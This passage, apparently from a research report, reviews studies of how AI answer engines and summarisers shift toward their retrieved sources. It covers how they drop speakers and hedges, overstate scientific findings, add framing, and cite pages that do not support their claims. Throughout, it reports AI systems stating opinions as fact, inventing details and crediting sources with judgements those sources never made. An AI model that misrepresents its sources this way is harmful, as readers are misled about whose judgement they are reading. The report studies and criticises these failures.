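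A single dissenting argument could change the answers greatly. When Llama 3.1 405B saw only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, all its answers were negative. With one favourable argument included, only 6.7% were negative. For eight of the nine models, a lone argument moved the answers on at least one issue by more than 50 percentage points. These are the most striking cases, and a forced choice can turn a slight change of balance into a complete reversal. But they suggest that an engine may write a very different answer if it retrieves even one good page from the other side.

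### Why faithfulness scores miss the tilt

To catch invented claims, developers often test a RAG system for faithfulness, which is roughly the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents support. Suppose all five retrieved pages on rent control argue that it reduces building, and the answer repeats their case. The answer gets full marks because every claim has support. If the model adds from its own knowledge that the effect depends on exemptions for new homes, it loses marks because none of the five pages mentions exemptions. Yang and colleagues also note that an answer can do well on RAGAS, a set of measures for testing RAG systems, by faithfully restating a one-sided context.

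Faithfulness scores can also miss disagreement among the documents. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) note in *ConflictScore* that existing measures typically treat the documents as a single source and may pass a claim if any one of them supports it. In September 2025, they asked Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated. It answered that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone and left out exceptions, such as severe allergies, that some of its retrieved documents supported.

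Liu and colleagues instead check each claim against each document and count the claims that some documents support and others contradict. In one example, each of an answer's six claims has a supporting document, so the older kind of measure gives the answer a perfect 1.0. But other documents contradict four of the claims, so its conflict score is 4/6, or 0.67, where lower is better.

This measure works only if at least one document disagrees with the others. If all five pages agree, it detects no conflict and gives the answer the best possible score. To detect a tilt that began in retrieval, a checker has to compare the pages in the prompt with others the engine could have found.

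The researchers also had three models write reports from conflicting documents on 100 contested subjects. About half of the claims had documents both for and against them. Telling the models to hedge and acknowledge conflicts made little difference. GPT-5.4 Mini's score fell from 0.513 to 0.504 with these instructions, and to 0.502 with more detailed ones. The detailed instructions made Qwen3-32B's score slightly worse.

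The scoring may partly explain Liu and colleagues' result. If a report attributes one view to tenants' groups and the opposite view to landlords, the software may split this into two claims and mark both as conflicted, even though the attribution is what a reader needs. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility, which makes their result weak evidence that such instructions fail.

### Which evidence persuades a model

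When documents disagree, a model may favour some of them for reasons that have little to do with the quality of their evidence. In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, with one web passage supporting each answer. They recorded how often the model's answer agreed with each passage.

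The models' answers tended to agree with passages that closely matched the question. Adding a line to a passage to state which question it was about made agreement more likely, without adding any evidence. Adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in a neutral tone had no effect or made agreement less likely. A campaign page that repeats the reader's question might therefore influence the answer more than an academic review that uses other terms, such as "price ceilings". However, the models date from 2023 or earlier, and a close match to the question didn't predict which passages GPT-4, the most capable of them, agreed with.

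Search results usually contain more than two pages, and several may say the same thing. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 contested questions with about nine documents each. In one test, four models were given only documents that opposed their initial answer. The models reversed their answers on 63% to 68% of questions when the documents were all different, and on 70% to 77% when the documents were paraphrases of a single one. For Llama 3.1 70B, different documents were more persuasive when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more persuasive as the number grew. Repetition had less effect on this model when the prompt already contained a document from each side.

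Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated the effect of repetition from the effect of more people agreeing. They showed 13 models conflicting tables of facts about invented people, places and organisations, and varied the named source. The models generally preferred government sources, then newspapers, over private individuals and social media users. But when a table from a single social media user appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. Naming two users above one table had much less effect, so the models were responding mostly to the repeated text. Telling them to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences.

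If three newspapers print the same press release from a landlords' association, an engine might likewise give it the weight of three reports. This is an extrapolation, because the tables contained plain facts and no value judgements. An engine's preferences for particular sources also matter. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* found that such preferences sometimes completely overrode the content.

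Liu and colleagues describe a case in which a majority of documents misled a model. The model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, but not chewing it. When they told it that its documents conflicted and asked it to answer again, it switched to the wrong answer and cited four documents that called chewing illegal.

Asking a model which document influenced it isn't a reliable check. Naphade removed documents one at a time to find the one that influenced each answer most. Llama 3.1 70B identified that document on only 26% of questions, while guessing among the nine documents would be right about 11% of the time.

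### When the model already leans

Models often lean towards one side of an issue before they are given any documents. Triedman and Shmatikov found that in 38.6% of their combinations of model and issue, the model leaned at least 95% towards one side before it was given any arguments. *Echoes of Agreement (2025)* reports that supplied arguments shift a model's political stance towards the side they support, and that counter-arguments can reverse it. But every model that Triedman and Shmatikov tested on the full set had issues on which even one-sided arguments did not shift its stance. A few answers moved in the opposite direction to the arguments. For example, Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2 percentage points more favourable to a TikTok ban after it was given only arguments against one.

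An answer may agree with its sources without being influenced by them. In Naphade's study, the models' answers matched the majority of their documents on 68% to 73% of questions. But reading the full mixed set of documents changed the models' original answers on only 10% to 22% of questions, so many of the matching answers were ones the models would have given anyway. A study that only compares answers with their sources will overstate the sources' influence whenever the model already leans the same way.

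The model's leaning and the retrieval system's leaning may combine in a fairly simple way. *Mitigating Bias in RAG (2025)* found a roughly linear relationship, which can be written as:

answer's lean = a + b × retrieval's lean

Here a is the lean of the answer when retrieval is neutral, and b is the model's sensitivity to what it retrieves. If a is −0.2 and b is 0.5, a retrieval lean of +0.4 produces a neutral answer because the two influences cancel out. An engine can therefore give balanced answers from one-sided sources, and replacing those sources with balanced ones would make the model's own lean show in the answers. In the study, all the models were less sensitive to political bias than to gender bias.

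It isn't clear whether larger models resist their sources more. Naphade compared ten models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The fitted trend implies that documents shift the probability of a "yes" by about 18 percentage points in the smallest models and 12 in the largest, though individual models vary a good deal around that trend. But in one test in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, only the two largest Llama models followed the political lean of retrieval, while the others stayed near neutral.

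Adding documents to the prompt can also lead a model to take sides when it otherwise wouldn't. Triedman and Shmatikov found that, without any arguments in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 refused to choose a position on gun control 83.3% of the time and on reparations for slavery 74.4% of the time. These refusals disappeared once the prompt contained arguments, even when there were equal numbers for each side. Answer engines normally put documents in the prompt, so a model that declines to give an opinion in ordinary conversation may well give one when it searches the web.

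## What happens to a source's framing when it is rewritten?

An answer can take the same side as its sources and still treat their judgements in quite different ways. A model that rewrites the newspaper's sentence from the rent-control example can do four things with the landlords' judgement:

| Outcome | Possible wording in the answer |
|---|---|
| Kept with its speaker | "The landlords' association argues that rent control would choke off the supply of new homes." |
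| Kept without its speaker (laundering) | "Rent control would choke off the supply of new homes." |
| Removed | "The council held a hearing on rent control and housing supply." |
| Replaced by the model's own framing | "Landlords are fighting a plan to protect tenants from soaring rents." |

Some answers attribute a judgement only vaguely. "Critics argue that rent control would choke off the supply of new homes" names critics as the source, but readers can't tell that the critics are landlords. Removing a judgement can also slant an answer. If a page calls the killing of civilians a massacre and the answer calls it an incident, the answer makes the event sound milder.

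Someone has to compare the answer with its source to know which outcome occurred. Several of the best-known studies compare the answer with something else, such as a human-written summary, which limits what their figures can show.

### Losing the speaker

Much of the text an engine finds in the news reports what somebody said. In *SUMREN*, Gangi Reddy, Elfardy and colleagues (2023) had people mark the reported statements in 633 news articles, and these made up 45% of the text.

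The researchers then had trained annotators summarise what each speaker had said. Even in these summaries, a sentence may not name the speaker. One covers the views of Charles Hurt, opinion editor of The Washington Times, on how Democrats responded to the Capitol riot. Its first two sentences attribute the criticism to Hurt, but the last states that Democrats "don't seem to have any intention of doing any soul-searching". Anyone who reads the whole summary will take this as Hurt's opinion too. An engine that used only the last sentence would repeat the criticism without attributing it to him. A researcher who checked each sentence separately for a named speaker would wrongly count the last one as laundering, because the context already makes the speaker clear.

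A rewrite can also leave out both who made a claim and how uncertain it was. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, calls this "factwashing" and studies it in the memory systems of AI agents, which condense conversations into short notes for later use. One such system, mem0, was given the sentence "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg." It stored a note that Alice had been promoted to admin "around late July or early August 2026" and now had access. The note omitted that this was a rumour and added a date that nobody had mentioned.

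Kwon gave mem0 ten pieces of hedged hearsay, and mem0 stored eight notes. Kwon's checking software flagged five of them. It also wrongly flagged one of five notes based on confident statements, so these figures are rough.

How often rewriting removes a qualification seems to depend on the material. Kwon collected model-written notes that would mislead a later reader and sorted them by what had gone wrong. Of 20 misleading notes from conversations written to contain hearsay, 11 had lost a hedge, a speaker or a similar qualification. Only two of 29 from business emails had, and the other 27 contained claims that the model had invented or wrongly inferred, such as the claim that two people worked together in logistics, which it based on an email asking them whether logistics could build a report.

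News and campaign pages are probably more like the hearsay than the emails, since they are full of other people's claims, but no one has run this test on an answer engine. Kwon was also the only person to label the emails, and chose the same label only 70% of the time on a second pass, so the difference between the emails and the hearsay is more reliable than either figure.

Automatic checks can easily miss the loss. Kwon asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether each of 44 notes would mislead someone, and it missed 14 of the 20 that Kwon had judged misleading. Claude Sonnet 5 missed half of them. In their explanations, the models often pointed out that the core fact had survived. Faithfulness scores have the same weakness. An answer that states "rent control would choke off the supply of new homes" as fact can score well because those words do appear in the newspaper, after "the association argues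 that".

Searching for particular words doesn't solve the problem. When Kwon tested word lists against text that experts had annotated, the lists found 94% of explicit negations but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions. English has many more ways to attribute a claim than to negate one.

Some missing attributions are harmless. Kwon notes that a news summary can reasonably omit "according to the AP", but a memory system should keep the source of a rumour.

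### Which marks of doubt survive

A second paper, *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), tested whether the way a text expresses doubt affects how likely the doubt is to survive rewriting. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms, using the same words for the source and degree of certainty but placing them either in brackets after the claim or on separate lines with labels such as "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY".

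A model then compressed each claim together with seven filler notes, to a total of either 25 or 12 words. A separate model call, with no access to the original, judged whether the claim now appeared as a fact, as a qualified claim or not at all. These are the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 at 25 words, with rounding:

| After compression | Doubt in brackets | Doubt on labelled lines |
|---|---|---|
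| Claim kept with its doubt | 21% | 44% |
| Claim kept as a bare fact | 28% | 11% |
| Claim dropped | 52% | 45% |

Across both word limits, Haiku kept the doubt in 30.3% of cases with labels and 14.4% of cases with brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it more often (56.1% and 40.8%), but the gap was about the same. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before testing them on Haiku, and found a gap of 15.6 percentage points.

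Further tests separated the effects of labels, length and wording. Labels helped with both models, but padding the bracketed version with an irrelevant sentence did not help with either. Stating the doubt in full sentences ("This came from sales. It is unconfirmed.") rather than clipped phrases made a large difference for Haiku and almost none for Sonnet. Labels worked poorly when sources disagreed. In one case, the sales team named the Helsinki office as the owner of a client relationship, while the account plan listed Berlin, and a single "SOURCE" line had to include both.

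Web pages rarely label their claims like this. Reporters usually write something like "the association argues", which is closer to Kwon's full sentences, so whether the attribution is kept may depend on the model. Kwon's length limits were also extremely tight, and the effect was small at looser ones. Answer engines usually have more room, but their answers can still be short. The AI Overviews in one large study averaged 83 words and seven cited pages.

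### From one study to a general claim

Readers of science writing need to know which people and conditions a finding applies to, but a rewrite can drop that information. In an example from Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, "The treatment was effective in this study" becomes "The treatment is effective".

The research behind it, by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, is unusually useful here because it compares summaries with the texts they summarise. Ten models produced 4,900 summaries of abstracts and full articles from leading journals. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

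- a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", with no indication of how many people it applies to
- a result in the present tense, where the past tense would have tied it to the people studied
- a recommendation, such as advice to use a therapy, where a description would have reported only that patients benefited

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a conclusion of at least one of these kinds. The number was much higher in most models' summaries, and telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies generally made things worse:

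| Text | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Summaries by DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Summaries by ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Summaries by LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

No Claude model differed significantly from the originals, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 40, came close to the threshold.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three models with experts who summarise medical articles for the newsletter NEJM Journal Watch. The experts' summaries were about as cautious as the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Both the paper and the university describe this as "nearly five times" as likely, but 4.85 is an odds ratio, so the ratio between the percentages of summaries with broad conclusions would be smaller.

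One trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B rewrote this as a claim that the drug is "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The rewrite omits the placebo and the 26 weeks, much as the earlier example omitted the landlords' association. It also adds a judgement, because the trial's conclusion, as Peters and Chin-Yee quote it, makes no claim about safety, and "treatment option" comes close to a recommendation.

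Other changes in the study seem harmless. When researchers write that surgery "was associated with" less cancer and a model writes "is associated with", the study counts this as broadening, though few readers will notice the difference. Peters and Chin-Yee used the original text as their standard and didn't assess whether the broader claim was true, as it may be for a well-established finding.

They suggest that the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a later study of how laypeople, scientists and models interpret such general statements, suggests another possible reason, which is that models may be less sceptical of scientific claims because they lack the motives that lead people to doubt them. Neither explanation has much direct evidence yet.

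### Which sources the answer draws on

An answer engine usually has several pages to work with, so a judgement can also disappear because the model made little use of the page that contained it. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Answer Bubbles* using 11,000 real Google searches, 1,000 on each of 11 subjects. They entered each search into GPT-4o-mini, with and without web search, and into Google, which produced an AI Overview for 57.8% of the searches.

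The systems cited different kinds of source:

| Share of citations | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews | Ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedias and reference works | 27.3% | about 10% | about 10% |
| News outlets | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 13.4% |

Huang and colleagues found that the 100 websites AI Overviews cited most often overlapped by 68% with those in ordinary Google results, compared with 25% for GPT-4o-mini with search. Grossman and colleagues found a much lower overlap between AI Overviews and ordinary results, but they compared the pages returned for each query, whereas Huang and colleagues compared the most popular sites over thousands of queries.

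A citation doesn't show how much of a page went into the answer. To estimate this, Huang and colleagues took 1,100 answers from each of the two systems that search the web and split them into individual statements, about 16 per answer. They divided the cited pages into passages of about 100 words and used software to estimate the probability that each passage supported each statement. They then averaged these probabilities for each page to get its score.

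Their measure of evenness is the average distance between the pages' scores and the mean score for the answer:

unevenness = (|p₁ − m| + |p₂ − m| + … + |pₖ − m|) / K

Here p₁ to pₖ are the scores of the K cited pages and m is their mean. Suppose an answer cites three pages with scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.5, the scores' distances from it are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, and the unevenness is the average of those distances, 0.4 / 3, or 0.133. If the answer had drawn equally on all three pages, the unevenness would be 0. The study's average unevenness was 0.164 for GPT-4o-mini with search and 0.177 for AI Overviews, so a typical answer was somewhat less even than this example.

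The researchers then checked which kinds of page scored above or below the average for their answer. The differences are in percentage points:

| Kind of page | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 |
| Government | −4.2 | −3.5 |
| Highly subjective | −2.3 | −3.2 |
| Negative in tone | −3.7 (not significant) | −13.8 |
| Over 800 words | +3.9 | +4.6 |
| Under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 |

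AI Overviews also drew far less on social media and forums than on the other pages they cited (−22.1 points). Both systems favoured pages that often used words of explanation, such as "because", or words of certainty, such as "always".

Answer engines adopt the framing of some sources more than others. If an engine cites both an angry forum thread about rent control and a confident encyclopedia article, the article will probably have more influence on the answer. This doesn't reliably protect against slanted sources, because calm, assertive prose can also frame an issue. For example, "Rents rose because the city failed to build" gives a cause and assigns blame without emotional language, and these systems seem to favour sentences of this kind.

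But it isn't clear that tone is the reason. Forum posts are often short, and short pages did badly in general. The site that AI Overviews under-used most was Khan Academy (−31.1 points, based on only 21 cases), an educational site that has many video lessons and isn't known for angry opinions. Huang and colleagues examined one trait at a time, so they can't separate the effect of tone from that of length. Their scores also cover the whole page, but a model could leave out most of a forum thread and still repeat its one loaded phrase.

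### Hedging with and without search

Huang and colleagues also counted words that mark uncertainty, such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of the words in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, 1.5% in its answers with search, and 1.0% in AI Overviews.

These figures don't show that answer engines remove doubt expressed in their sources, because the comparison is with a model that answered without sources, not with the cited pages. If uncertain words made up 0.5% of those pages, the answers would be more hedged than their sources. There is also less reason to write "probably" when a model has just looked up a date. Huang and colleagues suggest in their discussion that the answers are less hedged than the sources warrant. That may be true, but to test it they would have to count hedges in the passages behind each answer.

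The 60% fall is especially hard to interpret because Google's AI Overviews run on a different model, Gemini, and use much shorter sentences. The 40% fall comes from comparing the same model with and without search, so it is better evidence that searching changes how a model writes.

The paper's abstract describes the language of confidence as preserved, which is too strong. The share of words such as "always" and "never" fell from 1.0% without search to 0.7% with search and 0.5% in AI Overviews. Words expressing uncertainty fell by a larger proportion, so the ratio of certain to uncertain words rose from 0.39 to 0.49 in both systems.

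The queries come from a collection Google assembled around 2018, and most are requests for information rather than opinion. Engines could hedge much more or much less on contested questions. Counting hedging words would also miss the changes Peters and Chin-Yee describe, since many of the models' overbroad conclusions contained "suggests" or "may".

### Framing that the model adds

A model can also add its own framing. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) looked for framing in 27 systems' one-sentence summaries of BBC News articles. They counted a summary as framed if it presented the story through a recognisable interpretation, for instance by assigning blame or using evaluative words.

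Three OpenAI models classified 15,499 summaries as "framed" or "not framed" by vote, and an expert labelled 320 of them. Agreement between the vote and the expert, corrected for chance, was 0.616. The expert found framing in 77.8% of the summaries the models classified as framed and in 16.3% of those they classified as not framed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these rates to correct the totals. If the models classified 60 of 100 summaries as framed, the corrected figure would be 60 × 0.778 + 40 × 0.163, or about 53. This correction assumes that the voting models have the same error rates on every system's summaries, including those by other OpenAI models.

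People framed about 53% of their summaries of political news and 31% of those about health and science. Larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, often exceeded these rates, and nearly all did for politics. Smaller models often framed less than people did, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. Systems trained on BBC summaries framed less than the same systems without that training, so a high rate of framing isn't inevitable.

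In one example, a person's summary of a BBC article cited a study which found that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A model's summary left out the study and said the country had been "hit by a growing scandal" over "meat products that contain animals". Some of the models tested are very old. If the article used the word "scandal", the model passed it on and the person left it out. Pastorino and Moosavi compare the models' summaries with people's summaries, not with the framing of the articles, so their results can't show whether a model added a framing or passed it on.

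Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, did compare summaries with their sources, though only for sentiment. Software labelled each text as positive, neutral or negative, and the summary's label differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), has a lower average (21.86%) but shows the direction of the changes. The ranges cover four models:

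| Change in label | News interviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to neutral | 8.9–13.1% | 2.8–6.9% |
| Positive to neutral | 1.9–2.4% | 6.2–21.2% |
| Neutral to negative | 7.3–8.6% | 0.5–0.8% |
| Neutral to positive | 2.0–2.9% | 1.6–2.6% |
| Negative to positive | 0.1–0.7% | 1.4–2.2% |
| Positive to negative | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–1.8% |

Most changes were towards neutral, which suggests that models remove judgements more often than they add them. The main exception is the neutral interviews that became negative. A model may have added the negativity or picked out the most critical remarks from a balanced conversation.

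A summary can be labelled differently from its source without distorting it. One reviewer praised a tablet's apps and appearance, complained at length about its storage and battery, and said they were returning it. The software labelled this review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. For someone deciding whether to buy the tablet, the summary seems fair enough.

Quan found in *Soft Deception by Design* that AI summaries made hotel reviews sound more positive than they were, especially for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. The effect nearly disappeared for five-star hotels. This is worrying because softening complaints helps the worst hotels most.

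Sentiment is only a rough guide to framing, since two equally negative articles about a strike can blame opposite sides. A project at UCLA aims to measure how summaries change the political lean and framing of news about Israel and Palestine.

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether changed sentiment affects decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The paper reports this as people being 32% more likely to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

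However, the researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version's data, only 1.6% to 4.0% of review summaries, depending on the model, completely reversed the framing in either direction. The most common change there was from positive to neutral, which would be more likely to put buyers off.

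## Do citations show readers whose judgement they are reading?

Links can show readers whose judgement an answer engine is repeating. If it writes "Rent control would choke off the supply of new homes" and links to a newspaper report that attributes the argument to a landlords' association, readers who open the report can see who made the argument and discount it. If the link goes to the association's own website, the address alone may warn readers who don't open it. A chatbot that answers from its training alone gives readers no source to check.

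Citations show readers whose judgement they are reading only if the engine shows the pages it used, the linked page supports the sentence, and the reader opens it. Researchers have measured all three conditions but have paid much less attention to whether the answer separates opinion from fact, which matters most for the laundering of value judgements.

### Pages read and pages cited

In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the pages that models read with the pages they cited in 13,929 answers from March and April 2025. The answers were collected by LMArena, a website that puts each user's question to two models. The models studied were search versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar.

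For each answer, the researchers counted the different pages in the model's search log and subtracted the number the answer cited. They call the result the attribution gap. If the log lists ten pages on rent control and the answer cites four of them, the gap is six.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in the log (median) | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Pages cited (median) | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Attribution gap (median) | 0 | 4 | 5 |
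| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |

The log showed no search for 34% of Gemini's answers and 24% of GPT-4o's, so these answers had no pages to cite.

GPT-4o's true gap is probably larger than the measured zero, because outsiders can't count any pages OpenAI leaves out of the log. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages missing from the log, so Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trims it to little more than the pages the answer cites.

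The gap also depends on how a company builds its system. When two models answered the same question, each extra page that a model read brought 0.19 to 0.45 extra citations, depending on the model.

To get these figures, the researchers assumed that a model used every page in its log, but a model can read a page without using anything from it. The models are also now old, and their answers came through the interface that companies offer to software developers, so the 92% doesn't show what people saw in Google's own apps.

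Still, an uncited page can shape an answer's framing more than a cited one. Suppose an engine takes its emphasis on housing supply from the investment firm's blog and a single statistic from the academic review, but cites only the review. A reader who follows the link finds a careful paper and can't tell that the emphasis came from the firm.

A link can also lead to the wrong place. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight engines excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each engine for the headline, publisher, date and web address. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, more than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The researchers had chosen excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace to the original within its first three results.

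More than half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 gave broken or invented links. Other links led to copies of articles, as when ChatGPT cited Yahoo News's version of a USA Today article. A reader who judges an article's slant by its publisher would then judge this one by Yahoo News instead of USA Today.

The 60% error rate is for tracing quotations, which few people ask an engine to do, and not for everyday citations. Citing sources for an ordinary question should be easier, because the engine can cite pages it has just retrieved.

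### Whether the linked page supports the sentence

Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang found in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements made by early answer engines.

AI Overviews did much better in the study by Xu and colleagues, who found support for 89.0% of 98,020 claims. In 41.9% of the overviews, every claim had support, while in 2.7% fewer than half did. The share of claims with support was above average for health (94.8%) and politics (93.7%).

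The true share of supported claims may be even higher. The researchers' software didn't collect pages from social media or YouTube, and many of the doubtful claims appeared in overviews that cited such pages. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. The software also marked some weather forecasts as wrong because the linked page had been updated since Google wrote the overview.

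Xu and colleagues also rated the credibility of the cited websites and report that it was largely unrelated to whether the claims had support. A website's reputation is therefore a poor guide to whether the cited page supports the claim.

A later study of AI Overviews produced a far lower figure. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements that could be checked. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual but had no citation. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview's advice included keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

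The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | trending searches on all subjects | health questions, averaging 44 words |
| What they checked | single facts | whole statements |
| Where they looked for support | every page the overview cited | the pages cited for that statement |
| Advice to the reader | left out | included |
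| Share supported | 89.0% | 56.7% |

The second row alone could account for a large difference. If a statement contains five facts and the page lacks one of them, the first method may count four successes out of five, while the second may count one failure.

Agnoli and colleagues also used stricter software. In a sample of 100 statements, people judged 67% to be supported, compared with 54% for the software. The 56.7% is corrected for this (the uncorrected figure is 47.1%), but the correction is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%. Oumi, which developed the software, found 67% of statements supported in an earlier evaluation of AI Overviews, so the difficulty of the health questions may also have contributed. The two studies can't show whether AI Overviews got worse between April and September.

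In the health study, Agnoli and colleagues also scored each overview against criteria that physicians had written for the question. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete than the others. The overviews that cited nothing, about 9% of the total, scored about the same as those with citations (40.4% and 39.2% of the available points).

The researchers suggest that Google's model may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or may write an answer first and then look for pages that agree with it. Their data can't separate these explanations from others, such as out-of-date pages. But if either is right, a reader who opens the link will find someone who shares the answer's judgement but may not be the source of it.

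### How a supported claim can be laundered

In 2025, journalists at Czech Radio asked Microsoft's Copilot what NATO does. Its answer included the claim that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". The source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra, and the journalist who checked the answer found that Copilot had presented his remarks as facts.

A support test, like a faithfulness score, can pass Copilot's sentence because the claim is on the cited page. The test doesn't check whether readers can tell that a politician was giving an opinion, so the sentence can have full citation support and still be laundered.

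Answer engines can also repeat a joke without showing that it is one. When Radio France asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity answered that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could now provoke hostility. This came from a satirical column, but the answer gave no sign that the column was satire.

A strict checker might reply that the interview supports only the sentence "Vondra says that NATO membership provides the best guarantees". That would be a better test, but it isn't the usual one. Xu and colleagues labelled claims as clearly supported, vaguely supported, contradicted, not mentioned, or disputed among the sources. They had no label for a claim that an answer repeats without saying who made it.

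Before checking anything, the researchers' software broke each overview into factual claims. The researchers instructed it to leave out "opinions, praise, hype, or value judgments", along with advice and speculation. This makes sense in a study of factual accuracy, since nobody can check whether a product is "impressive" by looking at a page. But if the software followed these instructions, it skipped much of what this report calls laundering.

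If an overview names the person who said something, the instructions tell the software to keep the name as part of the claim. "Vondra says that NATO membership provides the best guarantees" could therefore be tested as a fact about Vondra, while the same judgement without his name could be excluded as an opinion. An engine that stopped naming speakers might not score any lower on this measure.

*AttributionBench* (2024), a collection of tests for automatic checkers, uses "attribution" to mean that the evidence supports an answer. A system can therefore score high on attribution without ever telling readers who holds a view.

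### Opinion and fact in answers about the news

The NATO and Tesla answers come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The study is unusual in directly testing whether answers kept opinion apart from fact. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

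At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by accuracy problems (20%). In distinguishing "what is someone's opinion and what is fact", 6% of answers had significant problems and about 17% had lesser ones. The four assistants did about equally well.

The 6% probably understates the risk on contested subjects, because many of the answers contained little opinion that could be confused with fact. One question asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of the answers to that question, compared with 40% of the answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The EBU doesn't give an opinion score for each question, but it names Orbán and climate change as topics where assistants struggled to separate fact from opinion and attribute claims properly.

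The share of answers rated as having significant opinion problems also varied between broadcasters, from 1% to 17%. Differences in language and in how strict the journalists were may each explain some of this variation. The journalists also had a stake in the result, since their employers compete with these assistants for readers.

Naming a source in the sentence didn't always help, because the assistants sometimes named the wrong one. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics, although SVT had only reported the criticism. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of how climate change had raised the risk of fires in Los Angeles, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. In both cases, a reader would blame or trust the broadcaster for someone else's judgement.

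Journalists noted unverifiable or incorrect sourcing in 54% of Gemini's answers, typically a phrase such as "according to Radio France" with a link to another outlet or no link at all. They noted such sourcing in no more than 4% of any other assistant's answers. The questions may have encouraged these attributions, since each began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible.

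Assistants also added judgements of their own and credited them to broadcasters. ChatGPT wrote that Donald Trump had used "simplistic, even flawed" methods to calculate tariffs and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. The journalists found significant problems of this kind in 6% of the 2,221 answers that drew on their organisations' content. A reader who sees only the answer can't tell whether a judgement came from the cited source or from the assistant.

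The assistants had improved somewhat. By the BBC's ratings alone, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). In the same article, Luis Jiménez of the EBU's Eurovision News complains that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles "invisible to audiences". Readers of a news site use bylines and labels such as "opinion" or "interview" to tell whose judgement they are reading, but people given a link to the article see these only if they click on it.

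### How often readers open a source

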